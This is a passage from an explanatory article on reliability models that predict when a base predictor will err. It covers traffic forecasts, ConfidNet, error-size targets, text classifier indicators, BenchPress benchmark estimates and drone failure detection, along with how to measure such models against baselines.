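*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026), a study of methods for estimating treatment effects, notes that splitting the data to train several versions of a predictor takes more computation and, because each version trains on less data, gives less stable results. For the sleep study, Song and colleagues needed 320 rounds of training, 16 for each of the 20 test subjects. The tags also describe versions that are slightly weaker than the final base predictor, so they may overstate its misses a little. With traffic or other data in time order, splitting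 at random would let a model train on March to predict February, so it is safer to train on the past, tag the next month, and move forward.

### Hit or miss, or the size of the error?

Hit-or-miss tags match what users want to know, and a model trained on enough of them can estimate $r(z)$ directly. But the tags don't record the size of an error, so an error of 16 minutes gets the same tag as an error of an hour.

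A numeric target keeps that detail, but the most obvious one is not always the best. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) compared several numeric targets on ten numeric prediction tasks, including house prices and life expectancy. They trained up to 255 versions of tree-based predictors per task, then trained second models, called assessors, to rank new cases by the size of the predictor's error.

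Some assessors learned to predict the signed error, which also shows whether a prediction was too high or too low. When only the size of the error mattered, their rankings were worse on all ten tasks than those of assessors trained on the unsigned error. If a forecast is equally likely to be 20 minutes early or 20 minutes late, the best guess of its signed error is zero, the same as for a perfect forecast.

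The most successful target was a logistic error, which flattens out for large mistakes:

$$L=\frac{2}{1+e^{-B|e|}}-1,\qquad B=\frac{\ln 3}{\text{average }|e|}.$$

If the average error is 10 minutes, an error of 10 minutes scores 0.5, an error of 20 scores 0.8, and an error of 60 scores 0.997. Assessors trained to predict this score, with their predictions converted back, ranked squared errors better than assessors trained directly on squared errors, by a net eight tasks out of ten. For absolute errors, the margin was three tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that very large errors are mostly due to chance, and that squaring lets them dominate training.

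### ConfidNet and the probability of the true class

A predicted category is either right or wrong, so there is no size of error for a reliability model to learn. Corbière and colleagues instead used the probability that an image classifier gives to the true category. An image classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and engineers commonly take the largest of these as the classifier's confidence. When the classifier is wrong, the largest probability can still be very high, but the true category's probability is always lower and often close to zero. Nobody knows the true category when the classifier is in use, so the team trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate that probability from the image.

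Let $p_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the true category of image $i$, and let $K$ be the number of categories. The prediction must be a hit if $p_i$ is above one half and a miss if $p_i$ is below $1/K$. Between those values it could be either.

The team first trains the classifier and freezes it. ConfidNet takes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and passes them through five further layers to produce one number, $\hat c(x_i)$, between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference from the target:

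$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat c(x_i)-p_i\big)^2.$$

In a second phase, the team copies the classifier's feature layers and adjusts the copy to suit ConfidNet. The original layers stay the same, so the classifier's predictions don't change.

The extended paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), averages its results over five runs. Its main measure is AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that mark real misses, averaged over cut-offs from strict to lenient. A random score would have an AUPR equal to the miss rate, so a high AUPR is hard to reach when misses are rare.

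| Images and classifier | Softmax AUPR | ConfidNet AUPR | ConfidNet AUPR, trained on held-out data | Softmax AUROC | ConfidNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple network | 47.3% | 59.7% | 38.2% | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 36.1% | 45.5% | 31.9% | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| SVHN house numbers | 46.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 48.4% | 53.7% | 53.0% | 0.912 | 0.921 |
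| CIFAR-100 objects | 71.3% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 0.859 | 0.872 |

ConfidNet beat the softmax score in AUPR on all five, by a wide margin on the digits and a narrow one elsewhere. The held-out column seems to contradict the first step of the procedure, because ConfidNet usually did better when trained on the classifier's own training images. But the held-out sets contained only a tenth of the data. For MNIST, that is 6,000 digits, and a classifier more than 97% accurate gives ConfidNet fewer than 180 errors to learn from. Corbière and colleagues did not try out-of-fold labels, which would have supplied more errors without reusing fitted images. AUPR also measures only ranking, so it can't show whether a model trained on fitted images understates the risk.

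The team also cites the scarcity of misses to explain why the graded target helps. Suppose a library has 980 hits and 20 misses. Hit-or-miss tags give all 980 hits the same label, but the true-class probability separates a hit at 0.98 from one at 0.51, so the second network can learn from near misses as well as the 20 actual misses.

ConfidNet did modestly better in tests when trained with the graded target than with right-or-wrong tags. On CIFAR-10, its AUPR was 49.9% with the graded target and 48.0% with the tags. On the house-number dataset, the figures were 50.7% and 50.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the same method.

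Its lead over softmax may not carry over to other settings either. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that no prevalent method beat a softmax baseline across a range of realistic causes of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no method that consistently beat softmax across medical datasets. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still describes softmax confidence as the standard baseline.

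### Newer evidence on the target

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested ten binary classification tasks. Assessors trained to predict the logarithm of the true-class probability often ranked cases on two other scores better than assessors trained directly on those scores. The logarithm spreads out low probabilities, so a confident miss at 0.01 is well separated from a milder one at 0.1. This supports training on a graded target, but the study did not test right-or-wrong labels.

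Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *$TCP_\alpha$*, did include them. They object that the true-class probability can be identical for a hit and a miss. With 12 categories, a classifier might pick the right one at 0.44, or pick a wrong one at 0.46 while giving the right one 0.44. The target is 0.44 both times. Corbière and colleagues had tried dividing by the top probability, which moves every hit to 1 but puts this narrow miss at 0.96. Singh and colleagues keep hits at 1 and penalize misses:

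$$t=\frac{p}{\hat p+p+\alpha}\quad\text{for a miss},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true category, $\hat p$ is the probability of the chosen one, and $\alpha$ is a constant that they set to $1/K$. The narrow miss now gets 0.45, and no miss can get more than $1/(2+2\alpha)$, or 0.46 with 12 categories.

They tested the targets on two tasks in Indian classical music. One classifier identifies the raga, or melodic framework, of a 30-second clip and makes about one error for every eight correct predictions. The other detects vocal ornaments and makes about one error for every two correct predictions. For the raga task, they also tried balanced batches, which repeat the errors so that the reliability model trains on about one error for every two correct predictions. The table gives AUPR.

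| Target | Ragas, ordinary batches | Ragas, balanced batches | Ornaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax score) | 50.6% | – | 43.3% |
| Hit-or-miss tag | 25.9% | Not reported | 81.6% |
| True-class probability | 25.4% | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| Same, divided by top probability | 32.6% | 76.0% | 71.2% |
| Same, with penalty for misses | 74.3% | 96.0% | 86.0% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the second model learns more from graded targets than from tags. Their penalized target came first throughout, but the other results are less clear. On ragas with ordinary batches, tags and the plain true-class probability did about equally badly, and on ornaments, where misses were common, tags did better. Balancing the batches raised the score for the true-class probability from 25.4% to 83.1%, a bigger change than most changes of target produced. The paper reports no raga result for tags with balanced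 batches, so we can't tell how much of their poor result was due to the tags themselves. The penalized target also gives every hit the same value, so its success can't come from grading the hits, although the near-miss explanation would suggest that it does.

Balanced batches make calibration more important. If a hit-or-miss model trains on one miss per 2.2 hits when the real ratio is one per 8.1, it will overstate the odds of a miss by a factor of about 3.7. When it predicts a 50% chance of a miss, the real chance is about 21%.

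### A separate model or a second head

ConfidNet begins as a second head, a set of extra output layers attached to the base predictor's network, whereas the JamBayes reliability models were separate.

A head adds little computation because the base network has already computed the features. *FoMo X* (2026), which adds heads to a frozen network for detecting outliers, points out that engineers can train each head independently and add it later without retraining the network. A head that predicts errors well also suggests that the original output layer left useful information in the features unused. But a head needs access to the network's internals, and it can't distinguish two cases that the network represents identically. Corbière and colleagues' adjusted copy of the feature layers partly overcomes this limit but doubles the computation.

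A separate model can use information that the base predictor never receives. It can be as simple as the tree for the eight jams. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add that it can pool the records of many predictors and that an outside auditor can build it. If it uses only the input, it can estimate the risk of an error before the base predictor runs, which saves money when each run is expensive.

Developers can also train the predictor and its error estimate together. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) distinguishes this approach from adding a head or a second network. Joint training changes the base predictor, so a team that must leave a working system unchanged can't use it. It also makes results harder to interpret. According to Song and colleagues, earlier research traced the gains of two such methods mainly to a better-trained classifier, and much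 less to its ability to select which predictions to keep.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose an unheeded miss costs a driver 20 minutes, and a warning always costs 4, perhaps because the driver takes a slower but predictable road. If the estimated risk of a miss is $r$, leaving the forecast unflagged costs $20r$ minutes on average. Flagging it costs 4 whether or not the forecast would have missed. The flag is therefore worthwhile when

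$$20r>4,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r>\frac{4}{20}=0.2.$$

In general, the threshold for flagging a forecast is the harm done by a warning divided by the harm done by a wrong forecast that the user doesn't guard against. This ratio can be far below one half, so many correctly flagged forecasts will turn out to be right.

Of the invented service's 100 forecasts, the rule flags the 20 made after an accident, where the risk is 65%, but not the 80 ordinary ones, where it is 15%. The warnings take 80 minutes and the 12 unflagged misses lose another 240, for a total of 320. Flagging nothing would lose 500 minutes to the 25 misses, and flagging everything would take 400. If a badly calibrated model put the ordinary risk at 25%, the rule would flag every forecast and waste an extra 80 minutes, even though the model ranked the forecasts correctly.

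The calculation assumes that a warning prevents the whole loss. If drivers ignore half the warnings but each one still takes 4 minutes in attention and delay, a warning saves only $10r$ minutes on average, and the threshold rises to 0.4. If warnings prevent less than a fifth of the loss, none are worth showing.

When nobody can quantify the harm of a miss, a designer can instead limit the error rate, as Song and colleagues did at 5%. They tried a range of cut-offs on the four people reserved for this purpose and chose the one that kept the most labels within the limit. This works even with uncalibrated scores. However, the limit applies to the average, so very safe labels can offset risky ones. The team also trained a refined version to keep as many labels as the limit allowed. Coverage rose from 48.8% to 50.4%, but 10.5% of the labels that only the refined version kept were wrong.

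## Which signals show that a prediction is likely to miss?

The tree for the eight jams split on accidents and on the jam's age because those columns separated hits from misses. If nobody had recorded them, the program could have used only rain and the forecast itself. Designers have tried six kinds of input, each informative for a different reason.

### Kinds of signal

The base predictor's own output often shows how close the decision was. If a classifier gives 51% to one category and 49% to another, its margin (the gap between its top two options) is only two points, and a slight change in the input could reverse the choice. The predicted value can also affect whether a large miss is possible. A jam forecast to clear in 50 minutes can clear more than 15 minutes early, which is impossible for one forecast to clear in 5. However, a score computed from the output can only cover what the output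 contains. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tests such scores on a model that outlines anatomical structures in CT and MRI scans. When the model misses an entire structure, there is no outline to score, so the study counts those cases separately as undetectable failures.

The time and place, how long a problem has lasted and how far it has spread can help predict a miss if outcomes vary more in some situations than in others, or if the base predictor has fitted some situations badly. The JamBayes reliability models, for example, used the duration of jams and the share of blocked road.

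Predictors also tend to do worse on cases unlike those they trained on. An engineer can count similar past cases or measure the new case's distance from the training data. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) measures distance for medical images and warns that testing on pooled data can be misleading. Suppose the data comes from two hospitals, and one hospital's scans all look unusual and mostly get bad outlines. A distance score can then do well just by telling the hospitals apart, even if it can't find the bad outlines within either one.

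The amount of similar data a model has can also affect how predictable its misses are. *Context Matters* (2026) studies a model that outlines a body part after receiving example images with the outline already drawn. On X-rays of the femur, the AUROC of a classifier that predicts the model's failures rose from 0.60 when the model had one example to 0.92 when it had 32. The AUROC also rose on two other datasets but fell toward chance on X-rays of the pelvis.

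Disagreement among predictors reflects limited data but doesn't reveal an error they all share. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) includes an example. Two models' outlines of a polyp in a colon image agreed well, with an overlap of 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap with the true outline was only 0.467.

Internal activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. They can contain information that the output leaves out, such as how blurred an image is. *SAFE* (2025) uses them to predict when a robot will fail at a task. The robot's base model turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and the failure detector learns from the model's activations during successful and failed attempts. On tasks that were new to it, the detector outperformed the other methods in the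 comparison.

Finally, a reliability model can use information that was not in the base predictor's input. For example, many text classifiers discard most of a document's words before classifying it, but a reliability model can still use those words.

### Reliability indicators for text classifiers

In *Probabilistic Combination of Text Classifiers Using Reliability Indicators* (2002), Bennett, Dumais and Horvitz looked for signs of when a text classifier can be trusted. They extended the work in *The Combination of Text Classifiers Using Reliability Indicators* (2005). They called these signs reliability indicators, meaning variables whose values are linked to how well a classifier performs. Toyama and Horvitz had introduced the idea in 2000 for a system that tracked a computer user's head with several vision methods, each of which worked better under some lighting and colors than others.

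Bennett and colleagues used four classifiers to decide whether a document belonged to a topic such as "Health & Fitness". One was a decision tree, and another was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The other two estimated probabilities from word frequencies. The unigram classifier used only the words present in a document, while the naive Bayes classifier also used the absence of words. For each topic, all four used only the 300 or 1,000 most informative words from vocabularies of 15,000 to 195,000.

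The team wrote 49 indicators by hand, in four groups. After examining the trained models, they kept 35 for future work.

| What the indicators measure | Tested | Kept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the original document | 15 | 15 | Number of words |
| Information lost before classification | 12 | 12 | Share of the words discarded |
| Sensitivity to small changes | 20 | 6 | Variance of the word weights |
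| Votes | 2 | 2 | Share of classifiers that agree with the best one |

A long document provides more evidence, but it can also cause errors if the classifier treats related words as independent evidence. The share of discarded words measures how much of the document the classifier didn't use. A classifier might make a confident prediction about a page based on the 20 words it recognizes, after discarding 400 others.

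The variance indicator takes more explanation. In the unigram classifier, each word $w$ contributes a weight for or against topic $c$:

$$\log\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w\mid \text{not } c)}.$$

Suppose one document has four words with weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and another has four words with weights 3, −2, 2.5 and −1.5. Both add up to 2, so the classifier favors the topic equally in both. The variance of the weights is 0.005 in the first document and about 5.1 in the second. Deleting any one word from the first leaves a total of at least 1.4, but deleting the word with weight 3 from the second leaves −1, which reverses the decision.

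Bennett and colleagues combined the classifiers with a method they called STRIVE. They split the training data into five parts and collected predictions for each part from classifiers trained on the other four. They then trained a metaclassifier, a second-level model whose inputs were the four classifiers' outputs and the 49 indicators. One of the trees it learned, for business and finance pages, used the scores of the SVM and the unigram classifier, the variance of the unigram weights, and the share of words that favored the topic. The tree could therefore treat the same score differently in different documents.

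The metaclassifier predicted the topic, not the probability that a particular classifier was wrong, so it was not a reliability model and its results are indirect evidence about the indicators. The table gives error rates, averaged over topics, on web pages from the MSN directory and on news stories from Reuters and the Associated Press (AP).

| Method | MSN | Reuters | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier (SVM) | 4.55% | 1.57% | 0.49% |
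| Majority vote | 4.76% | 1.60% | 0.56% |
| Decision tree combining outputs only | 4.46% | 1.53% | 0.49% |
| Decision tree combining outputs and indicators | 4.34% | 1.57% | 0.49% |
| SVM combining outputs only | 4.50% | 1.43% | 0.49% |
| SVM combining outputs and indicators | 4.30% | 1.25% | 0.48% |
| Perfect choice among the four classifiers | 2.70% | 0.50% | 0.34% |

With an SVM as the metaclassifier, STRIVE made about 5% fewer errors than the best single classifier on the web pages and 20% fewer on the Reuters stories. Some of that improvement came from combining the classifiers' outputs, but the indicators themselves lowered the error rate from 4.50% to 4.30% on the web pages and from 1.43% to 1.25% on Reuters. With a decision tree as the metaclassifier, the indicators helped on the web pages but slightly hurt on Reuters. The AP results hardly changed, perhaps because even the most common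 topic covered only about 4% of the test stories, which left few errors to remove.

Bennett and colleagues report that all four groups of indicators were useful and that none dominated in preliminary analyses, but they give no results with a group left out, so it's hard to say which indicators helped. The 14 indicators they dropped all measured sensitivity to small changes, and either duplicated other indicators or had little effect.

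The team also added the indicators directly to the decision-tree classifier, without the outputs of the other three. Its error rate on the web pages fell from 5.83% to 4.47%, so the indicators must contain a lot of direct evidence about the topic. One of them, the share of words that favor a topic, is already a crude topic classifier. Some of STRIVE's improvement may have come from this extra evidence rather than from knowing when each classifier was reliable. A reliability model trained on hit-or-miss tags would have tested the reliability explanation more directly.

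### BenchPress and the scores nobody has measured

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) trained models to predict error and tested which circumstances make errors larger. Their base predictor, BenchPress, estimates an AI model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that the model hasn't been tested on. Developers report results on dozens of benchmarks for each new model, and running them all can take days and cost thousands of dollars.

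The researchers, who work at Microsoft Research, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible combinations had a score. BenchPress fills in the rest. It first converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. The estimate for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is then

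$$\hat x_{mb}=\bar x+(\bar x_m-\bar x)+(\bar x_b-\bar x)+u_m\cdot v_b.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the overall average, $\bar x_m$ the model's average and $\bar x_b$ the benchmark's average. The last term describes how well this model suits this benchmark, using two learned numbers for the model and two for the benchmark. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from everything else, the median error was 4.6 points.

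They then tested sixteen factors that might affect the error, seven about the benchmark and nine about the model. For some factors, such as the spread of scores, they checked whether the error rose or fell with the factor. For others, they deleted data and ran BenchPress again. For example, to test whether having a similar benchmark helps, they removed every benchmark whose scores correlated at 0.85 or higher with the target's.

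The table gives p-values for each factor. A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the observed one if the factor had no influence. The researchers measured error both as a percentage of the true score and in points, and accepted a factor only if the p-values for both measures were below 0.01.

| Factor | p (percentage error) | p (points) | Accepted effect |
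|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark** | | | |
| Fit to a two-factor pattern | 0.150 | 0.036 | None |
| Typical score | <0.001 | 0.054 | None |
| Spread of scores | <0.001 | <0.001 | Wider spread, harder |
| Number of known scores | <0.001 | <0.001 | More scores, easier |
| Strongly correlated benchmark | <0.001 | <0.001 | Easier if present |
| Amount of overlap with closest benchmark | 0.209 | 0.035 | None |
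| Other benchmarks on the same topic | 0.832 | 0.725 | None |
| **Model** | | | |
| Size | 0.101 | 0.263 | None |
| Reasoning model or not | <0.001 | 0.003 | Reasoning models easier |
| Typical score | <0.001 | <0.001 | Higher scores, easier |
| Fit to a two-factor pattern | 0.389 | 0.042 | None |
| Strongly correlated model | <0.001 | 0.004 | Easier if present |
| Amount of overlap with closest model | 0.033 | 0.309 | None |
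| Other models from the same company | 0.011 | 0.094 | None |
| Number of known scores | <0.001 | <0.001 | More scores, easier |
| Recent models in the training data | 0.002 | 0.002 | Easier if present |

All eight accepted factors remained statistically significant after correction for running 32 tests. Most of them concern how much relevant evidence BenchPress has, but score spread affects how large an error can be. If every model scores between 80 and 85 on a benchmark, even a poor method can't be far off, but if scores run from 10 to 90, it can miss by much more.

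Shared topic made no detectable difference. Removing the other mathematics benchmarks, for example, did not reliably make a mathematics benchmark harder to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that BenchPress benefits from observed correlations between scores, whatever the benchmarks' categories. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that a factor has no effect. The p-values for topic are far above the significance threshold, but one of those for models from the same company is 0.011, just above it.

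### Three reliability estimators

The researchers used these findings to build three reliability models, which they call reliability estimators. Each predicts the size of BenchPress's error on a score before anyone runs the benchmark. The three models are trained the same way and differ only in their inputs.

- The ensemble-spread estimator uses disagreement. It compares BenchPress's estimate with those of 14 alternatives, including versions of BenchPress with different settings, and summarizes the spread in eight numbers.
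- The matrix-support estimator uses eight facts about the available scores. These include the number of known scores for the model and for the benchmark, the benchmark's score spread, and the strength of the closest correlations.
- The hybrid estimator uses all sixteen numbers.

Each estimator is a small neural network that learns from errors on hidden scores and never receives the score whose error it is predicting. To test the estimators, Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the predictions by estimated risk and kept only the safest ones. With the hybrid estimator, the median error fell from about 4.6 points over all predictions to 3.10 for the safest 60%, 2.51 for the safest 40% and 1.83 for the safest 20%. The other two estimators did worse at 20%, although the paper shows their results only as curves.

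The researchers also turned each risk score into a range around the prediction. Suppose 90% of past errors were no more than four times their risk scores. A new prediction with a risk score of 3 points would then get a range of 12 points on either side. The table shows the width of these ranges. When two methods' ranges contain the true score equally often, the narrower ranges are more useful.

| Estimator | 80% range | 90% range | 95% range |
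|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 19.40 points | 27.43 points | 36.36 points |
| Matrix support | 20.39 points | 29.18 points | 38.75 points |
| Hybrid | 19.56 points | 27.01 points | 35.43 points |

Adding the matrix-support facts to the ensemble spread helped little by this measure. The 90% range narrowed by less than half a point, and the 80% range widened slightly. The two groups of inputs probably contain overlapping information, since methods tend to disagree most where there are few scores.

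The fall to 1.83 points may also overstate how useful the safest predictions are. The hybrid estimator has access to each benchmark's score spread, so its safest predictions may include many for benchmarks on which all models score about the same. Those predictions would be accurate but would help little in choosing between models. Comparing each error with the benchmark's spread would show how much this matters.

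More data made the ranges narrower. In a separate test on 23 benchmarks, the researchers revealed between 5 and 20 scores per benchmark and predicted ten others. The median 80% range was 32.3 points wide with 5 known scores, 25.3 with 10, and 23.0 with 20, so most of the narrowing came from the first five additional scores.

None of the estimators used information from outside the table of scores, but another experiment suggests that it could help. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, to predict hidden scores from those of five similar AI models. Its median error was 4.70 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, close to BenchPress's 4.63, and 3.50 with the names. GPT-5.5 may have remembered some published scores, so the advantage might disappear for a new benchmark.

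### Predicting failure from the raw image

BenchPress's estimators use a few summary numbers, but a camera image has thousands of pixels, and it is harder to tell which of them signal a likely error. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) showed that a second model can learn to predict a vision system's errors from the image alone. The model, ALERT, used 14 general descriptions of an image, covering properties such as color, texture and lines, to predict the errors of programs that label the parts of a scene, work out the camera's perspective or rate how memorable a picture is. Such a model can detect that an image is difficult without being able to find the right answer. For example, if a photograph is black and white, there is good reason to distrust a classifier that has to decide whether an object in it is red.

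Where the program had its own confidence score, that score often predicted failures better than ALERT did, but adding the two together worked better than either alone. When classifiers had to recognize attributes, such as "wearing sunglasses", in categories missing from their training data, ALERT beat the classifiers' own confidence on most of the four datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ALERT's training, which included examples of that kind of failure.

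Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, used the approach on a small drone that flew through a forest with one forward-facing camera. The base predictor estimated the distance to surrounding objects from the video. The drone then chose among 78 possible 5-meter paths based on which looked free of trees.

To label the images, the team also recorded the forest with a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. They treated the stereo result as the truth and scored each image by the share of paths that the base predictor had correctly marked as safe or blocked. This produced 60,000 labelled images without hand labelling. They split these into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, keeping continuous stretches of video together.

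The reliability model had one network for the current image and another for the motion between recent frames. It combined their features into a failure score from 0 to 1. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone left its planned path and moved sideways or up and down for three seconds, without turning, to get a view from which the base predictor might do better.

Daftry and colleagues compared this score with the base predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty. When they discarded the images that each method rated least reliable, the remaining distance errors were smaller with the learned score. The same was true for two other ways of estimating distance. With the least accurate of them, the program's own uncertainty was hardly better than chance at picking out bad images. In the ALERT results, by contrast, the program's own confidence often did better. A poor base predictor can evidently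 also give poor estimates of its own uncertainty, so the value of a second model depends partly on which base predictor it accompanies.

In flight tests, the drone with the reliability model flew an average of more than 1,000 meters before a pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. This was significantly farther than without the model, and the difference was greatest among dense trees. But the team had designed the emergency movements by hand for known problems, such as sudden rotation and glare. The flights tested the warnings and these movements together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

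Recent successors use the base predictor's internal activations instead of starting from the raw image. *LFA* (2026) predicts the errors of a network that detects vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians for automated driving. It combines activations from several of the network's layers and outperforms methods that use only one. *TRIM* (2026) applies a similar method to detectors that use laser scans, and tracks the activations over several moments. It labels a moment "Error" if the detector misses even one real object, meaning that it fails to place an object of the right type within a set distance of the real one. One version predicts whether such an error will occur a few moments later, which could give a car more time to respond.

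Unlike the drone's reliability model, which needed only the camera images, these methods can't reject an input before the base predictor has processed it.

### How many variables are enough?

JamBayes and BenchPress each use a small set of inputs, which suggests that a few variables are often enough. But those variables already summarize a lot of data, such as many road sensors in "percentage of cells blocked" and a large table in "correlation with the closest benchmark". Choosing them required someone to know what to summarize. Nobody had a short list of the visual conditions that cause trouble for the drone, so the team had a large network learn them from images.

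Even in robotics, though, a small set of signals can be quite informative. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts a robot's failures using only the movements that its base model commands, without the camera images. It cites earlier evidence that visual features tend to contribute less than signals with few dimensions. Still, none of the main studies here tested how many variables a reliability model needs by removing them one at a time, and Bennett and colleagues kept a fairly large set of 35 indicators.

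### Does a predictive signal explain the miss?

A signal can predict misses without causing them. BenchPress's errors are smaller for reasoning models, but these models may also be newer or have more published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that the associations they report are correlational. The tests that delete scores and rerun BenchPress come closer to identifying a cause, because they change one thing and measure the effect. They show that the predictor depends on those scores, so an engineer can respond by running more benchmarks.

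The drone's reliability model gave only a score, without a reason. Daftry and colleagues looked at the images behind its alerts and saw overexposure, fast rotation and open ground unlike the forest in the training data. These explanations are plausible, but the team had no true distances from the flights to check them against, and said the predicted failures were very hard to sort into types.

In *Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) grouped a classifier's mistakes by attributes that people can name, and turned the groups into a "specification sheet" describing when the classifier tends to fail. The sheets predicted failures in recognizing faces and animal species better than several other methods did, and people without technical training could follow them.

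An explanation of why a prediction is likely to miss is most useful when it points to a remedy. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) describes a robot that works out its position by tracking points in its camera images. If most of those points lie on the robot's own moving shadow, the robot loses track of its position. A second model learned that points on the shadow have larger errors, and the robot took those errors into account to avoid the failure.

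Without such an explanation, even accurate predictions may not help anyone fix the miss. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026), an AI agent outlines structures in medical scans and trains its own model to estimate the quality of each outline. Across different scans, the estimates correlated well with true quality (0.66 to 0.88), but for competing outlines of the same scan, the correlation was only 0.25. The agent could therefore identify difficult scans but could rarely tell which revision was better. Of 38 outlines that initially failed, it repaired 10 without the estimates, 11 with them, and 36 when given the true quality scores.

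## Is a miss easier to predict than the outcome itself?

Horvitz and colleagues expected it to be easier to predict whether the base predictor would hit or miss than to predict when a bottleneck would clear. At most bottlenecks, their reliability models were right more often than the base predictor. But this doesn't show that misses are easier to predict, because a model that predicts a hit every time matches the base predictor's accuracy without learning anything.

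The problem is more obvious when the base predictor is very poor. A program that guesses lottery numbers is wrong almost every week, so a model that always predicts a miss is almost always right, even though it uses no information about lotteries. In general, if the base predictor's marginal accuracy is $A$, the better of the two constant answers (always a hit or always a miss) scores $\max(A,\,1-A)$. A reliability model's accuracy should be compared with that score.

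Neither is always easier to predict. Suppose jams at one bottleneck last anywhere from 10 to 90 minutes, and the base predictor's errors always follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. The length of a jam is fairly predictable, but every forecast has the same 25% chance of missing a 15-minute tolerance, so a reliability model can't tell which forecasts are more likely to miss. At another bottleneck, jams last about 30 minutes on ordinary days, but on match days they last either 5 minutes or 55, with equal probability. The base predictor forecasts the average, 30 minutes, every time. It is therefore off by 25 minutes on every match day, and a fixture list is enough to predict every miss, even though nobody can tell in advance whether a match-day jam will be short or long.

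A reliability model can succeed only if the risk of a miss differs between situations it can distinguish. The measure of success determines how large that difference must be.

### The baseline of always predicting a hit

Suppose a service has made 1,000 forecasts about traffic jams, and the reliability model's only input is whether each jam blocked a short or a long stretch of road when the forecast was made.

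| Jam | Hits | Misses | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 540 | 60 | 600 | 10% |
| Long | 210 | 190 | 400 | 47.5% |
| All | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 25% |

The reliability model predicts a miss for all 400 long jams and a hit for the 600 short ones. It catches 190 of the 250 misses. Of the 187,500 possible pairs of a miss and a hit, it gives the miss the higher risk in 102,600 and the same risk in 72,300. With each tie counted as one half, its AUROC is 0.74. But it is correct on only 540 short jams and 190 long ones. That total of 730 correct predictions out of 1,000 is lower than the 750 a model would get by always predicting a hit.

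The reason is simple. On the forecasts that the reliability model leaves unflagged, both models predict a hit, so they get the same ones right. They differ only on the flagged forecasts. If those contain $m$ misses and $h$ hits, the reliability model is right $m$ times and the constant model is right $h$ times. Over $N$ forecasts, the difference in accuracy is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{m-h}{N}.$$

Here the gain in accuracy over the baseline is (190 − 210)/1,000, or minus 2 percentage points. Accuracy beats the baseline only if misses outnumber hits among the flagged forecasts. If $q$ is the share of forecasts flagged and $p$ is the miss rate among them, the gain is $q(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, even if the flagged forecasts are much riskier than the rest.

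Meteorologists have long distinguished accuracy from skill. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group on the subject, defines accuracy as how closely forecasts agree with what happened, and skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes no expertise. The reference might be chance, the long-term average, or the assumption that present conditions will continue. The long-jam model's accuracy of 73% looks respectable, but its skill relative to the constant model is negative.

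### What JamBayes must have found

If JamBayes's results come from a fair test, the rule implies that at most bottlenecks the reliability models had found situations in which the base predictor was wrong more often than right. For example, a model could raise accuracy from 75% to 80% by flagging 10% of the forecasts, if three-quarters of those were wrong.

Even a well-built base predictor can miss most of the time when the possible clearing times are widely spread. If they follow a bell curve, a forecast at its center misses a 15-minute tolerance more than half the time once the standard deviation exceeds about 22 minutes. With a 30-minute tolerance, the standard deviation would have to exceed about 44 minutes. The designer's choice of tolerance therefore affects whether a reliability model can beat the baseline.

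On yes-or-no questions, a base predictor that always picks the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time in any situation it can recognize. A second model with the same information therefore can't predict misses more accurately than a constant model that always predicts the base predictor will be right, however well the second model separates safe cases from risky ones.

### Choosing a measure

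The same two models look very different under other measures. For the Brier score, the long-jam model outputs the true rates, 10% and 47.5%, and the constant model always outputs 25%. In the last row, the service keeps 600 forecasts and withholds 400. The constant model doesn't distinguish between forecasts, so the service chooses at random which ones to withhold.

| Measure | Constant model | Long-jam model |
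|---|---|---|
| Correct hit/miss calls | 75% | 73% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.154 |
| Error rate among the 600 forecasts kept | 25% | 10% |

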